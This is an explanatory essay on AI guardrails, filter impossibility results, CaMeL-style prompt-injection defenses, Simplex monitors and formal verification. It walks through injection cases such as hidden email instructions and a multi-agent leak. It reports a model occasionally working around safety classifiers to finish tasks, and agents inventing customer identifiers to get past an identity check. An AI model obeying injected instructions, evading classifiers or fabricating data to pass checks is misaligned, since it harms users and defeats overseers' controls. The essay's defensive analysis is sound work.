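Suppose two guardrails each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%, or 2.5 requests in 1,000. If they always miss the same requests, the second adds nothing and 50 get through. In general, for two guardrails with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

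m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 5% and a correlation of only 0.3, the share is about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high as with independent misses.

Layers also combine their false alarms. Suppose each guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and all their errors are independent. The service can combine them in two ways:

- If it blocks a request when either guardrail flags it, it catches 99.75% of the harmful requests but raises about 9,965 false alarms per million requests. Only 9% of its blocks are right.
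- If it blocks a request only when both flag it, it raises about 25 false alarms, and 97% of its blocks are right. But it catches only 90% of the harmful requests.

A cascade reduces the loss in the second arrangement by making the first guardrail flag traffic very readily. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first stage passed 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05% in the end. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the first flagged. The second stage cannot catch attacks that the first misses, because they never reach it.

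Real layers of guardrails are unlikely to be independent. Ball and colleagues used the same guardrail to check both the prompt and the reply. Llama Guard let through 34% of the jailbreak prompts. It then let through 59–67% of the replies to those prompts, depending on the language model, so 20–23% of the original attacks passed both checks. If the checks had been independent and each had missed 34%, only about 12% would have passed both. Some of the replies that passed may have been harmless, however, in which case letting them through was correct.

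Layers help more when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues built linear probes that use the language model's internal activations, as well as classifiers that use the text. On attacks by human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which probably makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. All the classifiers were also trained on the same kind of data, so every layer could miss a type of harm that the data didn't include.

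### What theory rules out

Better training can lower these error rates, but several results show that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be perfect. Each result leaves some kinds of protection possible.

#### Filters weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues base their main result on time-lock puzzles, which their creator can make quickly but everyone else needs a set amount of time to solve, however many computers they have. In the usual version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes.

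With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can subtract multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent without changing the remainder, which leaves 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are very large, cryptographers know of no shortcut that works without knowing them.

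The theorem concerns any source of sufficiently varied, harmless prompts. It states that there is a language model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The model has time to solve a puzzle hidden in the prompt, and the filter doesn't. The result depends on four conditions:

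- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter has much less computing power than the model.
- The filter can't read the model's weights or internal activations.
- The model behaves in the special way the proof requires.

The second condition is realistic, because guardrails are usually much smaller than the models they protect. The fourth has the weakest connection to practice. In an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, and that some language models already behave differently in training and in use. Anthropic's monitoring also found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, occasionally worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task. This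 is evidence that a model won't always cooperate with its guardrails, but it is very different from the behaviour in the proof.

The theorem rules out a weak external filter that works for every possible model. It doesn't show that a filter for one particular model must fail. It also doesn't cover linear probes, because they read the model's activations. Nor does it cover a filter as powerful as the model, but then someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals.

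They prove a similar result for filters that check replies, even filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when harm is difficult to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that building an output filter is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

#### Filters that judge meaning

Papernot, who called for admission control in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on its limits, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper first considers requests and replies that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set, unless the set contains every behaviour or none. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise every harmful program. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov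 and colleagues also prove a result for replies of limited length.

That result assumes that the model can follow any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter sees only the reply. For example, a model might have four possible replies, two of them forbidden. Under some code, each permitted reply could stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that doesn't know which code the user has in mind would have to block the permitted replies too. Its only consistent options are therefore to allow every reply or to block every reply.

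The strict result doesn't cover a filter that checks the request as well as the reply, which is one argument for exchange classifiers. It also doesn't cover filters that use the model's internal activations. Glukhov and colleagues add that harmless replies from separate conversations can sometimes be combined into something harmful, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect this.

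A provider can avoid much of the problem by allowing only replies that people have approved in advance, though this makes the model far less useful. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend treating filtering as a security problem, which includes controlling access and monitoring users. The NCSC's later advice on prompt injection is similar.

#### Any finite set of guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a broader claim. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel proved in 1931 that a mathematical theory with finitely many starting assumptions must either leave some truths unproved or contradict itself. According to NIST's summary, Vassilev concludes that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

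The theorem can only apply to systems that remain useful, since a guardrail that blocks every request lets nothing through. It also doesn't establish how rare the successful prompts are. It would apply equally to a guardrail that fails on a tenth of attacks and to one that fails on a single prompt nobody would find in a lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt.

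### The case for guardrails without a proof

Defenders can accept all these results and still argue that guardrails are worth having. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails after each discovery, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have.

The effort of getting past a guardrail matters most when an attacker needs many successes. In its 2025 report on safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic assumed that someone building such a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If an attacker needs 30 answers and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, the attacker will need an average of 600 attempts, of which 570 will be blocked and logged.

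The logs also reduce the false-alarm problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an ordinary user who sent 600 harmless requests would get about three flags. One flag is weak evidence of bad intent, but 570 flags on one account are much stronger evidence. Flag counts are less informative for a biologist whose legitimate questions often trigger the classifier, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. An attacker who finds a single method that works on most questions also doesn't need repeated attempts, which is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on finding such methods.

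Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon researchers bypassed them and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of the bypass, it imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By the time the government lifted the controls 18 days later, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

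The breach may not have helped attackers much, because Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company has since proposed rating each breach by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. These ratings could help developers fix the most dangerous failures first.

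Making attacks harder and fixing failures afterward offer less protection when one successful attack is enough to do the damage. If a hidden instruction in a doctor's letter makes the hospital's system send a patient's records to a stranger, blocking the same instruction the next day won't get the records back.

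## When can an output or action be checked exactly?

The hospital could keep those records from a stranger without recognising the hidden instruction. Ordinary software could check every recipient against a list of approved insurers and refuse to send records to anyone else, whatever the letter made the model try.

Unlike a verifier, a checker of this kind examines each output after the model produces it and rejects any that breaks a rule. The model can be arbitrarily large and unpredictable, because only the checker has to be correct, and the checker can be small enough to verify.

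An output can be checked exactly only if some procedure takes the input and the output, always finishes, and accepts exactly those outputs that meet the specification. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. Reading a road sign doesn't meet this condition, because checking the answer "stop" means reading the sign again.

Where such a checker exists, it provides the membership check that Goodfellow and Papernot's guarantee needs. If it accepts f(x), then x belongs to C, the set of correctly handled inputs. If it rejects f(x), the system can generate another answer or abstain. Nobody knows in advance for how many inputs the model's answer will pass, and a bad model's answers might all fail.

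Most checkers test only part of the specification. For example, checking recipients against a list of approved insurers prevents a system from sending patient records to anyone else, but it wouldn't stop the system from sending an approved insurer the wrong patient's file.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics comes closest to fully meeting the condition. A proof in the proof assistant Lean spells out every step, and a small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model could write the numbers as 2a and 2b, and their sum as 2(a + b). If it wrote both numbers as 2a, the argument would cover only pairs of equal numbers, and Lean would reject the proof.

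Because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs, a model can write a hundred of them before a right one without misleading anybody. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, calls the pairing of language models with proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven", because nobody has to trust the model. Donaldson had never used the proof checker Lean before turning to AI for help with a theorem that connects the random generation of structured data with the theory of computation. With the AI's help, Donaldson made very rapid progress on what became a sizeable proof.

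Lean guarantees that an accepted proof establishes the theorem as written, which may differ from the theorem the writer had in mind. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because no such number exists. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

### Machines with a backup controller

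For a moving machine, the useful check is whether it can still get back to safety. The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches control between them. The safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it need not match everything the advanced controller can do.

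Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that stands upright at the end of a rotating arm and falls unless a motor keeps correcting it. A neural network with 769 parameters controls the motor. The monitor describes the pendulum's state x by four numbers, which are the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm, and calculates an instability index:

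xᵀPx

The index is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the four numbers. The researchers chose the weights, P, so that the safe controller should be able to recover the pendulum from any state with an index below 1.

In a simplified version of the monitor that uses two numbers, the index is (lean/10)² + (speed/50)², with the pole's lean in degrees and its speed in degrees per second.

1. The pole leans by 4 degrees and is falling at 15 degrees per second. The index is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the network stays in control.
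2. Somebody pushes the pole. It now leans by 8 degrees and is falling at 35 degrees per second, so the index is 1.13. The monitor disconnects the network and gives the motor to the safe controller.
3. The safe controller reduces the lean to 2 degrees and the speed to 10 degrees per second. The index is 0.08, which is below a second threshold of 0.1, and the network takes over again.

The gap between the two thresholds prevents the controllers from constantly switching back and forth.

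The real monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and calculates the index in less than half a microsecond. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back can take almost 4 milliseconds, about 10,000 times as long as that calculation. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. When the researchers pushed the real pole, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller brought it back.

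In the simplified example, the monitor acts only after the index has passed 1, when recovery is no longer certain. To guarantee recovery, it would have to predict the next state and switch before the pendulum left the safe region. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because of tight limits on time and computing resources, and because their estimate of the safe region is cautious. They also simulated the safe controller from states along the region's edge, varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and it never failed. They note that such sampling "cannot provide an absolute guarantee", so the prototype is better evidence that the design works than that this pendulum will never fall.

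The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System applies the same idea to a human pilot. It monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground and intervenes when necessary to avoid a crash. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The system contains no neural network, but a pilot and a network pose the same problem for a monitor because nobody can verify either.

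A monitor can prevent only the dangers it can measure. One that measures distances could stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but not from driving through a junction after misreading a stop sign, because nothing in the car's position or speed reveals the mistake. The design also needs a safe action that is always available, and stopping, which works for a small rover, isn't an option for an aircraft in flight.

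### Fixed rules for software agents

A software agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or transfers money. Other software can inspect every call before it goes through. Some rules are easy to check this way, such as a limit on payment size. It is harder to check whether an attacker supplied the recipient's account number, because the number doesn't show where it came from.

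CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, keeps track of where data comes from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
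2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the email, it attaches labels that record the email's source and who may read it.
3. A "quarantined" language model reads the email and returns an address. This model can't use any tools, and its answer has to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
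5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. In this case the policy requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't a known one, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Neither the prewritten program nor the policy relies on recognising an attack. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The inbox won't be forwarded, because the privileged model has already written the program and no step in it forwards anything. If the email instead gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the program will try to send the reminder there, but the policy will stop it.

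#### What the rules cost

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings, such as banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. The attack figures in the table cover only the runs that finished.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
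|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Even without policies, over 99% of the attacks failed, probably mostly because the privileged model wrote the program before any untrusted data was read. The policies stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. Two of the five attacks that succeeded without policies involved a task that required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave control back to the attacker.

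Other tests also show strong security, but the share of ordinary tasks completed varies widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the full benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97. Although there were no attacks in that test, CaMeL's policies apparently blocked 26 tasks. In the other 22, the program didn't do what the user wanted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an earlier completion rate of 67%. Differences in the model and the software connecting it to the benchmark probably explain much of the variation.

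Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start approving everything, in which case the policy no longer protects them.

#### What the tracking can miss

CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues found some that they miss. Suppose a program starts with `rich = True` and changes it to `False` if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only if that change takes place. If the balance is high, `rich` stays unmarked, so the program can email a stranger whenever `rich` is true, and the stranger can infer from the email that the balance is high.

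Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose security they proved in Lean. Their proof covers any program the model writes, even if an attacker controls the model, as long as the program never uses a command that marks untrusted data as trusted. Developers must still label data sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools. When the model was allowed to mark data as trusted, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

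In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent was still doing what the user asked when it made that payment. A rule about where data comes from can block every payment based on that file or allow them all, but it can't separate genuine bills from fake ones.

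#### Several agents together

The guarantee can also fail when agents give each other instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without any policies. One read a database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

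The first two agents to handle the data treated it as untrusted. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as trusted instructions from its user and sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' defense sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the channels separated. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2. The total drop was about 14 points for the two strongest models, so better models may lose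 less.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

Most of these rules forbid actions, and an agent can satisfy all of those by doing nothing. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent should isolate a computer that an attacker may have compromised, but its plan leaves out that step. CaMeL's policies would not catch the omission, because they check one call at a time and a missing step produces no call.

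CaMeLoT addresses this by model checking the whole program before it runs. It can check rules such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve or escalate it". If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the violation and tries to repair the program. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had designed the plans to show this difference. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unknown until the program runs, so CaMeL still has to check them then.

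*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents and found no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for a whole task. Checking actions as the agent takes them is the most mature method, but its guarantees cover one step or a few.

In one study of agents handling customer transactions, checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a safety rule. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax". Agents that couldn't get past an identity check invented customer identifiers, and when the monitor blocked those, they invented more without making progress on the task.

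*The Verifier Tax* (2026), the study behind these figures, uses the term more narrowly, for the extra work that checking adds. It tested only two fairly small models, with 9 billion and 20 billion parameters, and leaves open whether the gap persists in much larger ones. It also suggests an exact check for the invented identifiers that rejects any identifier no earlier tool call returned. Software can do this from the record of calls, without judging the agent's intentions.

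Checking doesn't always reduce the number of finished tasks. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which applies the rules while the model is writing a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of being blocked. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The verifier tax therefore seems to depend on what happens after a rule forbids an action. However, Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims, including the verifier tax, the lowest of four certainty ratings.

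### Text checked by logic

Automated reasoning checks try to bring similar certainty to written answers. Amazon offers them as part of Bedrock Guardrails. The hospital could use such a check on its draft requests for knee scans:

1. Before the system goes live, a language model translates the insurer's policy into logic, and people review the result. A scan is covered exactly when weeks ≥ 12, or when weeks ≥ 6 and referral = true, where "weeks" is how long the patient has been in pain.
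2. The drafting model writes, "The scan is covered because the patient has had seven weeks of pain and has a referral." A language model translates this into weeks = 7, referral = true and covered = true.
3. A solver looks for a case in which the policy and the patient's facts hold but the scan isn't covered. It finds none, so the conclusion follows from the policy.

If the patient had no referral, the same policy would make "covered" false, and the solver would reject the draft. Confident wording can't change the solver's verdict, as it can an LLM judge's.

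But either translation can be wrong. Suppose a draft mentions seven weeks of "referred pain", which is pain felt away from its source, and the translating model records referral = true. The solver then approves a scan that the insurer doesn't cover, because its deduction is valid but starts from a false premise.

Dantas and colleagues call this problem the "translation bottleneck". They cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for specifying a starting situation, the available actions and a goal. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but the PDDL matched the intended problem only 24.8% of the time. About 71 of every 100 of its translations would therefore pass a syntax check but describe the wrong problem. The best model trained for the task matched the intended problem 34.2% of the time. Newer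 models may well do better, and this is another claim that Dantas and colleagues rate as very uncertain.

Some systems reduce these errors by asking the user to clarify ambiguous requirements or by dividing long ones into simpler parts. In CaMeLoT, the language model chooses from ten fixed forms of rule, such as "B is allowed only after A", and ordinary code translates the choice into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still choose the wrong form or swap A and B.

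The hospital's experts can review the translated policy once and reuse it for every request, but reviewing each draft's translation would take much of the work that the check was supposed to save. Even a perfect translation wouldn't show that the patient has been in pain for seven weeks, because the solver takes that claim from the draft.

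## Could better methods or AI-written proofs close the gap?

Three obstacles separate today's proofs from the guarantee that Goodfellow and Papernot wanted. For most machine learning tasks, nobody can write down what counts as a correct answer (specification). The work of checking a network can double with each undecided ReLU (computation). And a proof about a network may not hold for the product that contains it (deployment). Researchers have proposed ways around all three, and since late 2025 language models have made proofs much easier to write. None of this would help if a model couldn't be both accurate and robust, a possibility Goodfellow and Papernot raised in 2017.

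### Does theory favour the attacker?

Under the "no free lunch" theorem, all classification algorithms are equally accurate on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets. Suppose three photographs are missing from the training data, and each could show a stop sign or a yield sign. There are eight possible labellings, and any three guesses are right half the time when averaged over all eight. An algorithm can do better only because some labellings are more likely than others in the real world.

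Goodfellow and Papernot noted that this average includes worlds in which changing a few pixels actually turns a stop sign into a yield sign. A defence against small changes assumes that they don't alter the correct answer, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. They left open whether attackers have an inherent statistical advantage or defenders have one for a broad set of problems.

Later theory includes cases where accuracy and robustness conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a problem like this one. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and a hundred weak features each equal 0.3y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.87% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can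 reverse that average, reducing accuracy to 0.13%. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate.

In general, suppose the strong feature is right with probability p, and the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least twice its average size. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

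δp/(1 − p).

With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, however much data or computation it uses.

The conflict arises because the attacker can make inputs from one class look like inputs from the other. Photographs may not have this problem at the values of ε that researchers use. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes in several standard datasets were more than 2ε apart. If that held for every legal image, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would exist. It would give any altered image the class of the legal images within ε of it, which would all belong to one class.

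Training might still fail to find that classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a problem in which one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as the square root of the number of input values. The drop in accuracy that certified training causes on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably due more to current methods and limited data than to an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Such a conflict is unavoidable for much larger perturbation balls, because they contain images of other classes.

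### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out an ambitious plan for proving that advanced AI is safe. A system would need three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

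The world model lets a specification refer to outcomes as well as outputs. An engineer can define a collision using the positions of two cars, although nobody can define which pixels show a stop sign. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety can be defined for a whole vehicle even when correct object recognition cannot. This is probably the best available answer to the specification problem. However, a proof about a car that steers by camera must also cover the images its camera could record in each situation, so some of the difficulty moves into the world model.

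The plan ranks possible versions of each component. World models range from simulators that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers have levels from 0 to 10, and only the top three provide strong guarantees. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that cause failures, is at level 4 or 5.

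The guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most w at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − w)^n. For a thousand steps and w = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires w to be about one in a million, and someone has to justify that figure with evidence.

People are especially hard to predict, so a world model can instead list everything a person might do and require a proof for each possibility, as the VerticalCAS benchmark does for a pilot. A longer list is more likely to include what the person actually does, but it makes the proof harder. If the list includes a pedestrian jumping in front of a moving car, no controller can be guaranteed to avoid a collision.

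This plan mainly addresses specification and deployment. For computation, it relies partly on future AI systems that could find the proofs.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough to include them in one. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to programming errors. Eliminating those errors would cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

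Dickson thinks biology is even further out of reach. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, an advanced simulation modeled one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

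Some of this disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%. Dickson says the models that structural engineers use produce estimates rather than guarantees. Martinez Suñe replies that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can include probabilities. But a proved probability still depends on the world model. When that model is uncertain, the result is still useful, but it is closer to a careful engineering estimate than to a mathematical guarantee.

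Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer in part that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify the AI's safety. This is less convincing, because a proof has to cover every case while a harmful plan has to work only once, and the AI's knowledge might be in a form that no verifier can use.

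Narrowing the question could also help. A reader commenting on Dickson's article pointed out that the original plan included DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, a goal that doesn't require simulating a body. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a verifier could prove that it never skips the comparison. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

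No such list exists for harmful persuasion. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, suggests that the approach could help with AI systems able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on that reply asks how anyone could write a mathematical description that safely covers everything a human mind might do. The plan's supporters haven't shown how to produce such a proof, though neither Dickson nor the commenter has shown that it's impossible.

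### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this plan since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's original aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that enforces those guarantees.

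Ammann, the programme's director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. ARIA has also cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay specialists to develop.

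The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall, which could protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Its verified components included seL4, the small core of an operating system, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

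A firewall suits verification because engineers can state exactly which messages it should let through. The programme's first applications therefore use AI to build verified software, though the original plan was to verify the AI's own behaviour. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called the idea of useful proofs about the wider world "risible", but another thought AI could still help secure software.

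Ammann still hopes to certify physical systems later in the programme, specifically those that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, as in the Simplex design. The programme also supports work on neural certificates like those in the cersyve benchmark. Finding a certificate can take a lot of computation, but checking one should take much less.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about software used to take a lot of work. According to Donaldson, the 8,700 lines of code in seL4 needed around 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 for each line of code. Repairing the proofs after one later change to the code took about a person-year.

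Language models have sped up proof writing. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the proof in about 96 hours with little human help, while a comparable proof written by hand had taken several months. A Microsoft team also used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, producing over 100,000 lines of proof within weeks.

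Models are also good at finding invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop in a program repeats. For a loop that adds up a list, an invariant could be "the total equals the sum of the numbers read so far". People often struggle to find a suitable invariant, but software can check a suggested one.

Donaldson is less sure that AI can help with the exponential growth that limits automatic verifiers, because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". Proof search is also intractable in general, but Donaldson suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than solving a hard logic puzzle. That is plausible for ordinary software, because its programmers usually had reasons for thinking it would work, and a proof can spell them out, but trained networks don't come with such reasons. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025),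 proving things about networks in a proof assistant is infeasible because networks are massive and have no meaningful subcomponents.

AI-written proofs may be more useful for verifying the software that runs a model. Donaldson and colleagues have started Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model's weights define a mathematical function for computing the next token from the preceding ones. Keystone aims to prove that a heavily optimised program still implements that function. Success would narrow the gap between a network and the program that runs it, but the proof would hold equally for a model that gives harmful advice.

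### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that a specification expresses what people wanted. Donaldson therefore thinks reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI can write proofs. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give a useful example. A program has to sort the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the rest where they are. It should turn [5, 1, 2, 4] into [4, 1, 2, 5]. The specification needs three conditions:

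- the output contains the same items as the input
- the items at the other positions haven't moved
- the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in order

If the author forgets the first condition, a program that returns [0, 1, 2, 0] also meets the specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does.

To measure how often models make such mistakes, Yang and colleagues asked six of them to write specifications for 164 short programming problems. Their test, COINS, puts known inputs and outputs into each specification. A language model then tries to prove that the specification accepts the right outputs, and the specification fails if the model can prove that it accepts a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% of its specifications passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1%.

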